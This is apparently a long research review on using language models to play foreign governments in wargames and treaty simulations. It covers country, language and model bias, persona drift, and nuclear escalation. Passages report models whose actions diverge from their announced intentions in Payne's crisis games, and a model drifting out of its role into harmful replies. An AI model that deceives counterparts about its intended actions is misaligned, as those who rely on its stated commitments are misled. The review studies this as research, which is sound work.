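A better experiment would use an open model available in both a base version, without assistant training, and a chat version, with it. Researchers would run each version from the moment when Norway tries to board and collect a few hundred replies, with and without the penalty. They would count nuclear threats, personal messages from the leader and disproportionate acts. The table gives the result to expect if a single cause explains all the caution.

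| Version tested | If the penalty is the cause | If assistant training is the cause | If the training text is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no penalty | Bolder | Still measured | Still measured |
| Base model, with penalty | Still measured | Bolder | Still measured |
| Base model, no penalty | Bolder | Bolder | Still measured |

The real result would probably be a mixture. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so a bolder reply might only mean that the model had ignored the prompt. The researchers should also include a version with a deadline, because Payne found that GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended crises but resorted to strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline made defeat certain.

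The same set-up could test whether the model responds to NATO. Researchers would keep everything the same up to the boarding attempt, then have Norway board, send a written protest or withdraw. If the model's replies were equally forceful in all three cases, the reviewers would be right that the pressure was predetermined.

### A profile of the leader

The institute's main remedy is a behavioural profile of the leader. The original prompt told the model to act as "a coordinated apparatus" under Putin and the Security Council, but did not describe how Putin makes decisions. A future version would set out the leader's tolerance for risk, personal triggers, preferred signals and threshold for disproportionate action. The model would weigh its institutions as before, then filter the result through this profile. The institute also proposes larger shifts in behaviour during play, such as a much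 greater appetite for risk after a humiliation or a sharp retreat after NATO commits substantial forces.

A profile like this would probably change the model's play. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested three ways of writing an appetite for risk into a persona. With all three, the agents' measured risk-taking closely followed the level in the description, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Descriptions based on broad personality traits also changed how the agents learned from experience. A prompt that calls a leader "suspicious and domineering" could likewise change how a model interprets a concession, even if the prompt's writer only wanted a bolder player.

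However, a profile may not fully override the model's own tendencies. In Payne's crises, one of the two powers had a risk-tolerant leader, yet each model kept its distinctive style whichever side it played.

The bigger danger is that the designers write the stereotype into the profile themselves. The reviewers described a Russia driven by paranoia and fear of humiliation, and convinced that the West will back down. If the designers put this in the prompt and the simulated Russia then lashes out after a humiliation, the same reviewers might find it much more realistic, but the model would only be repeating their own description. Similarly, the leaders in Snow Globe went to war more often when their instructions told them to. A profile stating that Chinese leaders regard foreign inspectors as a national humiliation would lead the simulated Beijing to reject the compute cap, and a reader who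 had not seen the prompt might mistake this for a finding.

There is still a good case for using profiles. The specialists may be right about Putin, and a written assumption is easier to challenge than one the model has absorbed from its training text. Planners can then use the simulation to explore a conditional question, such as what Beijing might do if its leaders care more about status than about the American lead. They could commission profiles from specialists who disagree and give most weight to results that hold under every profile. They could also check each profile against past decisions that its author did not use, and have people other than the author judge the output.

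### The CIA's virtual presidents

The CIA was simulating individual leaders before the Arctic game. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (January 2025), a syndicated New York Times story, describes a tool the agency had developed over the previous two years that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts have long combined public information with spies' reports to write profiles that predict how leaders will behave, and the chatbot helps with this work.

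The story does not specify what the chatbot draws on. It may use the same mix of public and secret material as the profiles, which would give it an advantage over a commercial model limited to what leaders and commentators have published. Using secret material would also make the tool very hard for outsiders to check.

No accuracy figure appears to be public. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the chatbot as an app that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply, but this doesn't show that it can predict a president's decisions. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA wanted the public to know about the chatbot, unlike many of its projects. The New York Times story presents it as part of a drive to work more closely with technology companies, which gave the agency a reason to advertise it.

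Newer reports add little about the virtual leaders. Modern.az's *Putin's "twin" created* (2026), a short item from an Azerbaijani news site, mentions "digital twins" of Putin and Xi Jinping but names no source. Better-sourced news from the same month concerns other tools. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI assistants would help analysts with basic tasks but not think for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency had already produced one report with no human involvement. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) quotes remarks in which CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology.

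The CIA is unusually well placed to test its virtual leaders. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin explains that American policymakers cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, so the agency recruits sources with access to them. Analysts could record what a virtual president says about a coming decision and compare it with what such a source later reports the real president said in private. The agency may already do this in secret.

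### Published tests of simulated politicians

Most public tests of simulated individuals involve legislators, who leave far more evidence than presidents do. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) gave a language model access to each member's own tweets. The model wrote new tweets that were largely indistinguishable from real ones, and the researchers used these to predict votes and estimate how likely a member was to cross party lines. Garely, writing in the Spectator, argues that public figures have spent their careers publishing the data needed to train their replicas. That is plausible for members of Congress, whose votes, speeches and donors are on public record, but China's top leaders leave no comparable record.

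Even with good records, a model's own political bias can skew its portrayal of a politician. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* found a centre-left lean in the predicted votes. The lean also appeared when the researchers used invented debates to test whether the simulated members would keep to their positions. The models followed their personas more closely when they wrote an open answer before picking an option and when they had more information about the politician. A simulated president should therefore probably reason in free text before choosing from a list of options.

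*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a test design that would suit simulations of foreign leaders. It builds simulated Swiss lawmakers from parliamentary records for 2003–2023 and evaluates them on twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The records end before the votes, so they cannot contain the results, but some results may be in the underlying model's training data.

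Simulations of famous crises lack this safeguard. *From Script to Stage* (2025) scored a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis by how closely the American and Soviet players matched what the two governments did in 1962. The user's opening request was to "reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", which specified the result to aim for. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), 93% of 60 runs of a simplified version of the crisis ended in de-escalation, as the real one did. The training text probably included the historical outcome, as in WarAgent's replays of the world wars, so neither result is evidence of foresight.

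### What specialists can and cannot judge

Specialists are good at spotting mistakes, and their corrections would improve almost any simulation. They know, for example, that Russia does not sell liquefied gas to Poland and that a convincing simulation of the Russian state has to include the GRU. They can also tell whether a move resembles what a country has done before.

The reviewers are much less able to say whether the country would make that move now. Nobody knows what Russia would have done about the boarding, and the National Security Institute itself says that a simulated adversary's behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. The reviewers and the model also share many sources. If these describe Russia as a master of deniable pressure, the model will reproduce that pattern and specialists will recognise it, whether or not it is accurate. The reviewers' complaints have the same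 weakness, because Western writing also often portrays the Kremlin as volatile and easily humiliated.

Judging the model was also harder for the attachés because they had just played against it. Some said its fast replies kept them under constant pressure, but that speed came from the software and is not evidence of how fast Moscow decides.

A convincing imitation can also be an inaccurate forecast. In *Point of Order* (2025), crowdworkers compared short excerpts from real civic meetings with simulated ones and identified the real excerpt 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The simulated officials sounded authentic, but this test could not show whether the real officials would have voted the same way.

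None of the twelve delegations in the Arctic game was Russian. A Russian player would help. In a German wargame in December 2025, the exiled Russian scholar Alexander Gabuev played Putin. According to Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026), the red team had three members and faced nine people acting as the German government. Gabuev knows Russian politics much more closely than most attachés do, but like them he is outside the Kremlin, and as an exile he may have strong views about Putin.

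Organisers could learn more from specialists' reviews by asking for predictions first. Each specialist would read the scenario up to the boarding attempt and independently write down what Russia would probably do. They would then rank several unlabelled replies, some from the model and some from human red teams that included Russians. If the specialists' predictions differed widely, their approval of the model's reply would mean little, because they would have found many other replies just as plausible.

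## Changing only the country, the language or the model

The specialists who reviewed the simulated Russia found it too rational, but they could not tell why from a single game. A simpler experiment can isolate one possible cause at a time. Researchers write a scenario about an unnamed "Actor A", then replace that label with one country after another and leave every other word unchanged. If a model recommends force to one country in 50 runs out of 100 and to another in 20, the gap comes from the country's name, apart from some chance variation. Researchers can change the language of the prompt or the model in the same way.

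A briefing on the compute cap could describe a country eight months behind its rival in AI and call it China in half the runs and France in the other half. The difference in how often the model accepts the cap would show what it associates with China beyond the facts in the briefing.

### What a difference between countries can show

Such a difference does not prove that the model relies on a stereotype, because real states differ too. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Giving both countries the same advice would ignore this difference. For this reason Jensen and colleagues, who tested eight models on nuclear policy, decline to call the differences they found bias. That would require independent evidence of how much the answers for the two countries should differ.

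Treating countries alike can also be a fault. A model that gives foreign inspectors the same weight when it plays Beijing as when it plays Paris may be applying one Western idea of government to both.

Most of these tests also have the model advise a country rather than play one. A model's advice on what a state should do may differ from its prediction of what the state would do, so the country effects below are only indirect evidence about simulated governments.

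### Country effects

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, has run two large tests of this kind with the company Scale AI. The older one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), turned 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by swapping the countries involved. It tested seven models that newer ones have since replaced. When the only options were to use force or not, three of them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, a small Llama 3.1 and Qwen2) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India.

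A model that stereotyped autocracies as aggressive would have shown the opposite pattern. Perhaps the training text contains so many accounts of American and British interventions that force looks like a normal option for those two countries. The choice of scenarios probably does not explain the gap, because the results were mostly the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios shared by all five countries.

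The United States was at the other end of the ranking in a test of nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues placed nine nuclear-armed states in 76 crises and counted how often the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. The average rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine. North Korea had the highest rate in seven of the eight models, all except Claude. France's rate was close to Russia's and China's was just below Britain's, so the ranking did not divide the West from everyone else.

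Part of this order may make strategic sense, since the United States has powerful conventional forces and less need for nuclear threats. But the models may also have learned to associate North Korea with recklessness, and the test cannot separate the two explanations. A country's name can matter more than a strongly worded briefing. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised the rate by 21 percentage points, whereas adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised it by at most 8 points.

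Together, the two tests rule out describing a model with a single label such as "hawkish about China". A model's advice to a country depends on the kind of decision, so tests of military crises are weak evidence of how the same model would portray Beijing in talks on a compute cap.

### How writing about a state becomes a caricature

The nuclear researchers read a small sample of answers by hand, and 25% of those for China cited its no-first-use policy. This is a good sign, because the models were using a specific fact about China as well as a general impression. However, a planner wants to know whether China's leaders would keep this public pledge while losing a war, and public text cannot settle that.

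The same problem affects everything a model learns about a government, because outside commentary and official statements far outnumber records of private debate. English sources dominate even specialised collections such as PolicyCast, which makes the imbalance worse. Jensen and colleagues also cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

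The way a model generates text can then exaggerate the majority view in its training data. Suppose that 80 of 100 articles say that China would never admit foreign inspectors, and 20 describe terms on which it might. A model set to choose the most likely continuation could write a refusal in every run. A higher temperature restores some of the minority view, but even a perfect 80 to 20 split would reproduce the opinions of people who write articles about China, and Chinese officials could be split quite differently.

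A caricature therefore has two parts that researchers can measure separately. One is an exaggerated difference between countries, which a country swap can detect if there is a reference point. The other is a loss of variety within a country, which a swap does not measure. Pham and colleagues' AI race study measured lost variety directly, though for companies rather than countries, and found that some models' play was much less varied than people's.

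Random variation between runs does not reproduce the disagreement among real officials, who differ for reasons connected with their jobs, their careers and what they know. In the nuclear test, DeepSeek was asked each escalation prompt five times and gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the prompts. A better test would have a model play fifty Chinese officials and scholars from different institutions, then compare the spread of their views on a compute cap with the spread among real Chinese experts. If a simulated army officer and a simulated trade official disagreed only as much as two runs of the same character, the model would have failed to reproduce the disagreement that comes from their different backgrounds.

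### The warning about DeepSeek

Changing the model affects answers about as much as changing the country. In the nuclear test, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Both companies are Chinese, so the developer's nationality does not explain this gap. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences between models to nationality either.

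Some of CSIS's shorter articles put much more emphasis on a model's country of origin. *Hawkish AI?* tested DeepSeek-V3 on the older foreign policy scenarios and linked its escalatory advice to that of "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2". But it also reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's small Llama gave similar advice, while GPT-4o and Claude were significantly less hawkish, so American models were at both ends of the range.

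In May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* gave a stronger warning. It cited a new study of nuclear decisions in which DeepSeek stood out. Jensen and colleagues' August paper on nuclear policy has some of the same lead researchers but different results.

| | CSIS, May 2026 | Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Seven | Eight |
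| How often DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons | More than 10% | Under 2%, like every other model |
| Most frequent nuclear threats | DeepSeek and Qwen, around 20% | GLM (22%) and DeepSeek (20%) |
| Advice to acquire nuclear weapons | DeepSeek and Qwen significantly more often than others | Almost never, with no significant difference between any two models |

The August paper does not explain the change. The researchers may have used different versions of the models or revised the scenarios. The later paper is better evidence, since it comes with its scenarios, prompts and answers and reports five runs of every prompt. That evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek threatens nuclear force more readily than most models, but not the claim that it often recommends nuclear use. DeepSeek's threats were also erratic, with 78% of its nuclear answers coming from prompts to which it gave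 a non-nuclear answer in another run.

An official who had read only the May article before the summit would have had a figure at least five times too high for the model tested in August. A simulation of the Chinese government that uses DeepSeek needs a new test of the exact version in use.

### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* describes an experiment designed to vary the country, the language and the model within one game. Eight models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada as Washington pressed for control of Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose from eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure, an appeal to an institution or a concession. The game is about territory, but a compute cap could also involve a strong state pressing a weaker one to accept its terms.

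The researchers planned 3,840 games in English, Danish and Mandarin and completed 3,604. Their own audit of the 3,615 saved files, which include a few reruns, found that a stand-in program, not a language model, had supplied the answers in many of them. The stand-in typically answered in about two thousandths of a second, while a real model took about 24 seconds.

| Language | Real model | Stand-in program | Uncertain |
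|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,185 | 317 | 70 |
| Danish | 0 | 428 | 98 |
| Mandarin | 0 | 415 | 102 |

The game therefore provides no evidence about the effect of language, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* largely acknowledges this by calling the language comparisons exploratory. The paper treats its English results as confirmed, but they apparently still include the 317 stand-in games, since they are based on 77,137 decisions, the same number as in the full set of English files.

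With that caution, the models differed widely in the English games. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an escalatory action 8.4% of the time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so 31.7% of the time. The wording of the scenario mattered about as much. Escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. In treaty simulations, a sentence about legal obligations could likewise change a government's behaviour more than the choice of country does.

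Chinese models were somewhat more escalatory as a group, but they varied widely. In a ranking that pools all the files, Kimi and GLM come first, while DeepSeek falls below the American model Grok and the French model Mistral.

The researchers identified 58 games in which the United States gained what it wanted from Denmark or Greenland without coercion, and they described this as an ability that only three models have. This is one of the main findings, but it is much weaker than it looks. Of those games, 49 were in Danish or Mandarin, and no file in either language is confirmed to have come from a real model. DeepSeek accounts for 32 of the 58, all with the same sequence of five moves. A model might favour one approach, but a scripted program is at least as likely to repeat itself so exactly.

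Judging by the number of decisions recorded for each model and role, the models also seem to have swapped roles in a fixed order, with GLM playing Denmark whenever DeepSeek played the United States. Even with real data, a success for DeepSeek could have come from GLM's willingness to concede. Anyone who has models play Washington and Beijing in treaty talks should assign the roles at random and try every pairing.

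The role also affected how often the models contradicted their earlier commitments. A program found such moves in 11–37% of the decisions made as Greenland, depending on the model, but in only 2–7% of those made as Russia. This does not fit the stereotype of Russia as a habitual liar. The figures again include stand-in games, and a small player such as Greenland, caught between two larger ones, may have good reasons to change course.

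### Language effects

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which an update has extended to models from 2026, provides better evidence on language. The researchers asked five American models, five Chinese models and one French model to agree or disagree with statements on seven disputes between the United States and China, in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. They measured the models' opinions and did not ask them to play a government.

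Models often agree with whatever a user puts to them, so the researchers also asked about a reversed version of each statement. For example, they asked whether a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would stabilise the strait more than destabilise it, and also asked about the opposite claim. The scale runs from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). A model that mildly agrees with both versions scores +1 and −1, which average to zero. Mistral agreed with statements more than any other model but scored only +0.05, so without the reversed versions its tendency to agree would have looked like an opinion.

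Switching from English to Mandarin moved all eleven models towards China, by 0.84 points on average. Switching to Portuguese, as a check, moved them by only 0.12, so most of the effect seems to come from what people write in Chinese rather than from leaving English. The developer's country had a similar effect. American models averaged +0.12 and Chinese models −0.75.

These two effects add together almost without interacting. If the shift is about the same for both groups, the averages work out roughly as follows:

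| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American models | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese models | −0.33 | −1.17 |

An American model answering in Mandarin thus ends up close to a Chinese model answering in English. A planner who compared only those two would conclude that the developer's country makes no difference.

The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the topic.

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
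|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar and the BRICS group of emerging economies | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

Technology is the closest of these topics to a compute cap. The American models clearly sided with Washington on technology, while the Chinese models were neutral on average. Using a Chinese model would therefore remove an American slant on chips, but it would not represent Beijing's position.

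Guey and colleagues also found a sign of Western framing in all the models, including the Chinese ones. When they asked in English about cultural values, such as whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy, every model leaned towards autonomy.

### A regulator that Beijing does not have

The text of a treaty can itself introduce Western framing into a simulation. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. Each country would have an AI regulator, independent of its politicians, that could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

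Independent regulators are familiar in London and Washington. In China, regulators work under the Party and the government, and tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. In 2020, for example, the authorities suspended the finance company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin, although the securities regulator had approved it. Under a clause that requires independence, Beijing would have to either change how it governs or create an agency that is independent only on paper.

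Local officials are another difficulty, because they gain from growth and prestige, and a successful AI company brings both. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting pollution and disabling air monitors. Enforcement improved when Beijing bypassed the local governments and sent its own inspection teams. Central control may enforce a compute cap better than the independent regulator that a Western drafter would choose, though it would help little if the leadership itself decided to cheat.

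Inspections can work without an independent regulator, as they do in China's civil nuclear industry. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration are both part of Party-led ministries, yet they work with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The system relies on technical competence and outside verification. The precedent is imperfect because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil plants to offer for inspection, whereas a compute cap would have to cover every large data centre.

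A researcher could use this contrast to test a simulated Chinese government for Western framing. Half of the runs would include a clause on an independent regulator, and the other half would replace it with central inspection teams and international verification. If the model has a Western framing, its responses might dispute the independent regulator's budget without mentioning which ministry it would belong to or what role the Party would have. If the simulated government accepted both versions equally often and raised the same objections to each, the simulation would be missing a difference that probably matters a great deal to the real government.

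### Prompting in Chinese

One remedy is to write the role prompt in Chinese. This changes a model's answers, as the 0.84-point shift shows, and probably draws on sources that an English prompt leaves out. It can also expose assumptions in the wording. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so in Chinese a treaty on AI safety may sound like one on national security unless the drafter explains the difference.

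But answers that favour China more are not necessarily closer to what its leaders would decide. Censorship limits what people can publish in Chinese on the mainland, so the model may repeat the official line instead of a foreign stereotype.

The direction of the shift is also uncertain for Chinese models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and found a measurable difference between Chinese and English in 15. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring penalises answers that repeat the Chinese Communist Party's position. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese but 1 in English, and Qwen and Kimi also scored slightly lower in English. Guey and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese models. The two studies used different questions, model versions and scoring, so both results could be valid for their own tests.

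Language can change decisions as well as opinions. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A careful team would run the compute cap scenario in both English and Chinese, with a Chinese specialist writing the Chinese briefing from scratch. If the answers differ, the team should report both, since neither language is known to give more accurate answers.

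### Using a Chinese model

There are good reasons to include a model from a Chinese company in a simulation. It may have more information about Chinese institutions, and it is less likely to have an American slant on Taiwan or chips. It could also raise concerns that an American model would leave out.

A Chinese model is a poor stand-in for the Chinese government, though. Chinese models differ too much from one another for nationality to determine their behaviour. ERNIE and GLM were at opposite ends of the nuclear test and leaned in opposite directions on arms control. If a planner used one of them to play Beijing, the choice of model would largely determine the result.

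Some Chinese models also avoid the subjects most important to these scenarios. ByteDance's Seed gave neutral answers or refused to take a side in 53.5% of the questions on Taiwan and 47.7% of those on technology. In a game, this limit set by the developer could be mistaken for a cautious negotiating position. Some American influence may remain in Chinese models too. *Hawkish AI?* mentions claims that DeepSeek trained its model on ChatGPT's output. If they are true, the model may have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits along with its skills.

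Chinese models are better used as a check on the others. If American and Chinese models, each prompted in both languages, all reject the compute cap without reciprocal inspections but accept it with them, the result does not depend on one developer or one language. The models could still all be wrong, because they were trained on many of the same sources.

### Removing the names

The most drastic remedy is to remove the real countries. Drinkall uses invented nations, and *TradeWar* uses stylised country labels that do not stand for real governments' policies. In *TradeWar*, each of six countries has domestic constraints, stocks and unmet trade targets that the others cannot see. One scenario resembles export controls because it closes a high-technology export route and adds a prohibitive tariff. Without real countries, a player's position depends mainly on its circumstances and much less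 on what people have written about a particular state.

Removing country names makes it easier to study the structure of a problem. A researcher could test whether a country that is behind in AI accepts a cap more readily when inspections are reciprocal, without the word "China" affecting the answer. Details of the setting may still evoke stereotypes about real countries. Drinkall ran 90 simulations across three regions partly to check for regional bias, which can remain even without the names. A model may also recognise China from a description of a one-party state with a large chip shortage and a rival across the Pacific, just as it may recognise a disguised world war.

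Removing China's name from the simulation removes caricature, but also the model's information about the Party, the ministries and China's past behaviour in arms control. The results are then no longer specific to Beijing. The researcher can put some of this information back as facts in the briefing, where critics can see each fact and dispute it or ask what happens without it.

Running both the named and unnamed versions gives more information than running either alone. Suppose "Country A" accepts the compute cap in 45 of 100 runs, but in only 15 when it is called China and nothing else changes. The name then accounts for the 30-point drop. The researcher could next add facts that might justify the difference, such as China's record on inspections, to the unnamed version. If acceptance falls to 20, those facts could explain most of the drop, and specialists can check whether they are accurate.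 If it stays at 45, the model is reacting to something else about China, and there is little reason to trust the 15% figure until someone identifies what that is.

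## Long games, drift out of character and escalation

A country's name or the language of a prompt can bias a single answer, but treaty talks take many rounds, and in each one the model's input includes the earlier exchanges and its own statements. Researchers have found that a model can gradually drift out of its role, often towards agreement, and that players can also push one another into a confrontation that no instruction called for.

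In an invented example of the first, a model plays Beijing in ten rounds of talks on the compute cap. For seven rounds it refuses foreign inspectors, citing sovereignty, while Washington repeats the same offer in friendly language. In round eight the model announces that "in a spirit of constructive cooperation" China will admit inspectors to all large data centres. Its private reasoning is one sentence, "A balanced outcome serves all parties." Nothing new has happened between rounds seven and eight. A planner who saw only the result might conclude that Beijing will give way if Washington is patient.

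### Why a role may fade

The invented role prompt for Beijing at the start of this reference is about 100 words long. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, the two players together wrote roughly 2,400 words of reasoning per turn. If a treaty simulation kept that much text per round in the model's context, the context would hold about 17,000 words by round eight, and the role prompt would be less than 1% of it. A model can still give a short instruction a lot of weight, but it is also continuing a long document that is mostly diplomatic conversation.

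Assistant training also pushes models towards agreement. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes "sycophantic collapse", in which a simulated visitor comes to agree with the other agent without engaging with what it says. In the paper's commercial setting, the concern is that a customer will wrongly appear ready to buy. In a treaty simulation, the same failure could make Beijing wrongly appear ready to sign. The paper's simulations also produced the opposite failure, a polite loop in which resistance neither rose nor fell.

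Players also copy each other's tone. If Washington thanks Beijing for its frankness, Beijing is likely to reply in the same style, and its reply adds to the pattern that later messages follow. Telling the players to argue may not help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions to debate made personas less stable.

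Simulated groups do not always move towards agreement. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) had groups of simulated people hold the same discussions of two economic policies. Some models reached consensus, while others stayed divided or moved further apart. Each group used a single model and the researchers repeated each set-up only three to five times, but the differences between models held for both policies. Polarisation appeared only among players with committed personas or group identities. This may partly explain why the actors in the export control simulations, who each had a stance label, never changed position.

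### Measuring drift

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside the model. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers averaged these over the answers that stayed in role. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant manner, then subtracted one average from the other:

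Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the characters

Projecting the activations from a turn onto the resulting direction gives a single number for how assistant-like the model is in that turn. Roles such as consultant, analyst and reviewer lie near the Assistant end, while ghost, hermit and bard lie far from it. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the Assistant end, the model took on other identities more readily. A strong push often made it write in a mystical, theatrical style.

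The drift they tracked runs the opposite way from the one in the treaty example. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant persona until its replies became harmful. Practical tasks such as coding kept the models close to that persona. Drafting an inspection clause is also a practical task, so it might pull a model playing a government back towards the Assistant, though that is a guess.

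A model playing a diplomat or trade negotiator may differ little from the default Assistant even in the first round, which would leave it little character to drift out of. In Llama, the traits nearest to the default Assistant included "diplomatic", "patient" and "strategic". When given roles such as lawyer and researcher, the models typically did the job while still describing themselves as an AI. Researchers could check this by recording the model's position on the axis in every round. They would need an open model, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders access to their models' activations.

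Repeated questions work with any model. *SPASM* (2026) puts the same questions to a persona as a conversation goes on, covering its concerns, emotions and motives. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the first answer:

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity between the answer at turn t and the first answer

A score of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The question about motives should reveal whether a character has replaced its own aims with generic, socially approved ones, as "a balanced outcome serves all parties" sounds like it does. *SPASM* also adds up the drift over the whole conversation. For a treaty, the later rounds matter more than the earlier ones because governments sign in the later rounds.

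Existing measurements suggest short tests miss much of the drift out of character. According to the review in *Attractor States*, LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that most critical failures came in the second half of long conversations. The other side in that test was trying to make the model break character, which negotiating partners normally don't do.

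None of these measures can tell drift from a sensible change of mind. If Washington makes the inspections reciprocal, Beijing's answers should move. Real governments also reverse themselves without giving a reason, perhaps because a leader wants a successful summit. To find out what happened in round eight, a researcher could restart the game from the saved record, 50 times for each of these versions:

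- **Nothing changed.** If Beijing accepts in only 3 of the 50 runs, the original acceptance was mostly chance.
- **The role prompt repeated at the end of the record.** If acceptances fall from 40 to 10, the role had probably faded.
- **The conversation replaced by a dry list of offers and replies.** A similar fall would point to the friendly tone.
- **Washington's offer made worse.** If Beijing accepts just as often, it is not responding to the terms.

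Language models vary a good deal from run to run, so a study that changes a scenario also needs runs of the unchanged version, which are easy to forget. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this variation in open-ended answers, where two replies can differ in substance even if they would fall under the same menu option.

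### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

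Each turn, a player announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, while the program scored each one from −95 to 1,000. The program also controlled the players' memory, letting old moves fade but keeping large betrayals.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72–75% of cases, and Gemini in only 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, which includes the use of tactical nuclear weapons, it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. In a treaty scenario, a simulated government that behaved this way could keep all its minor commitments, such as those on data centre visits,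 but break a major one on training runs.

The table counts nuclear thresholds by seat. Each model filled 14 seats, 12 against rivals and two against itself, so one seat accounts for about 7 percentage points.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
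| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, its highest move in a typical game scored 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, that score rose to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint. Just before GPT-5.2 struck, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change.

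Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest move any model made was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

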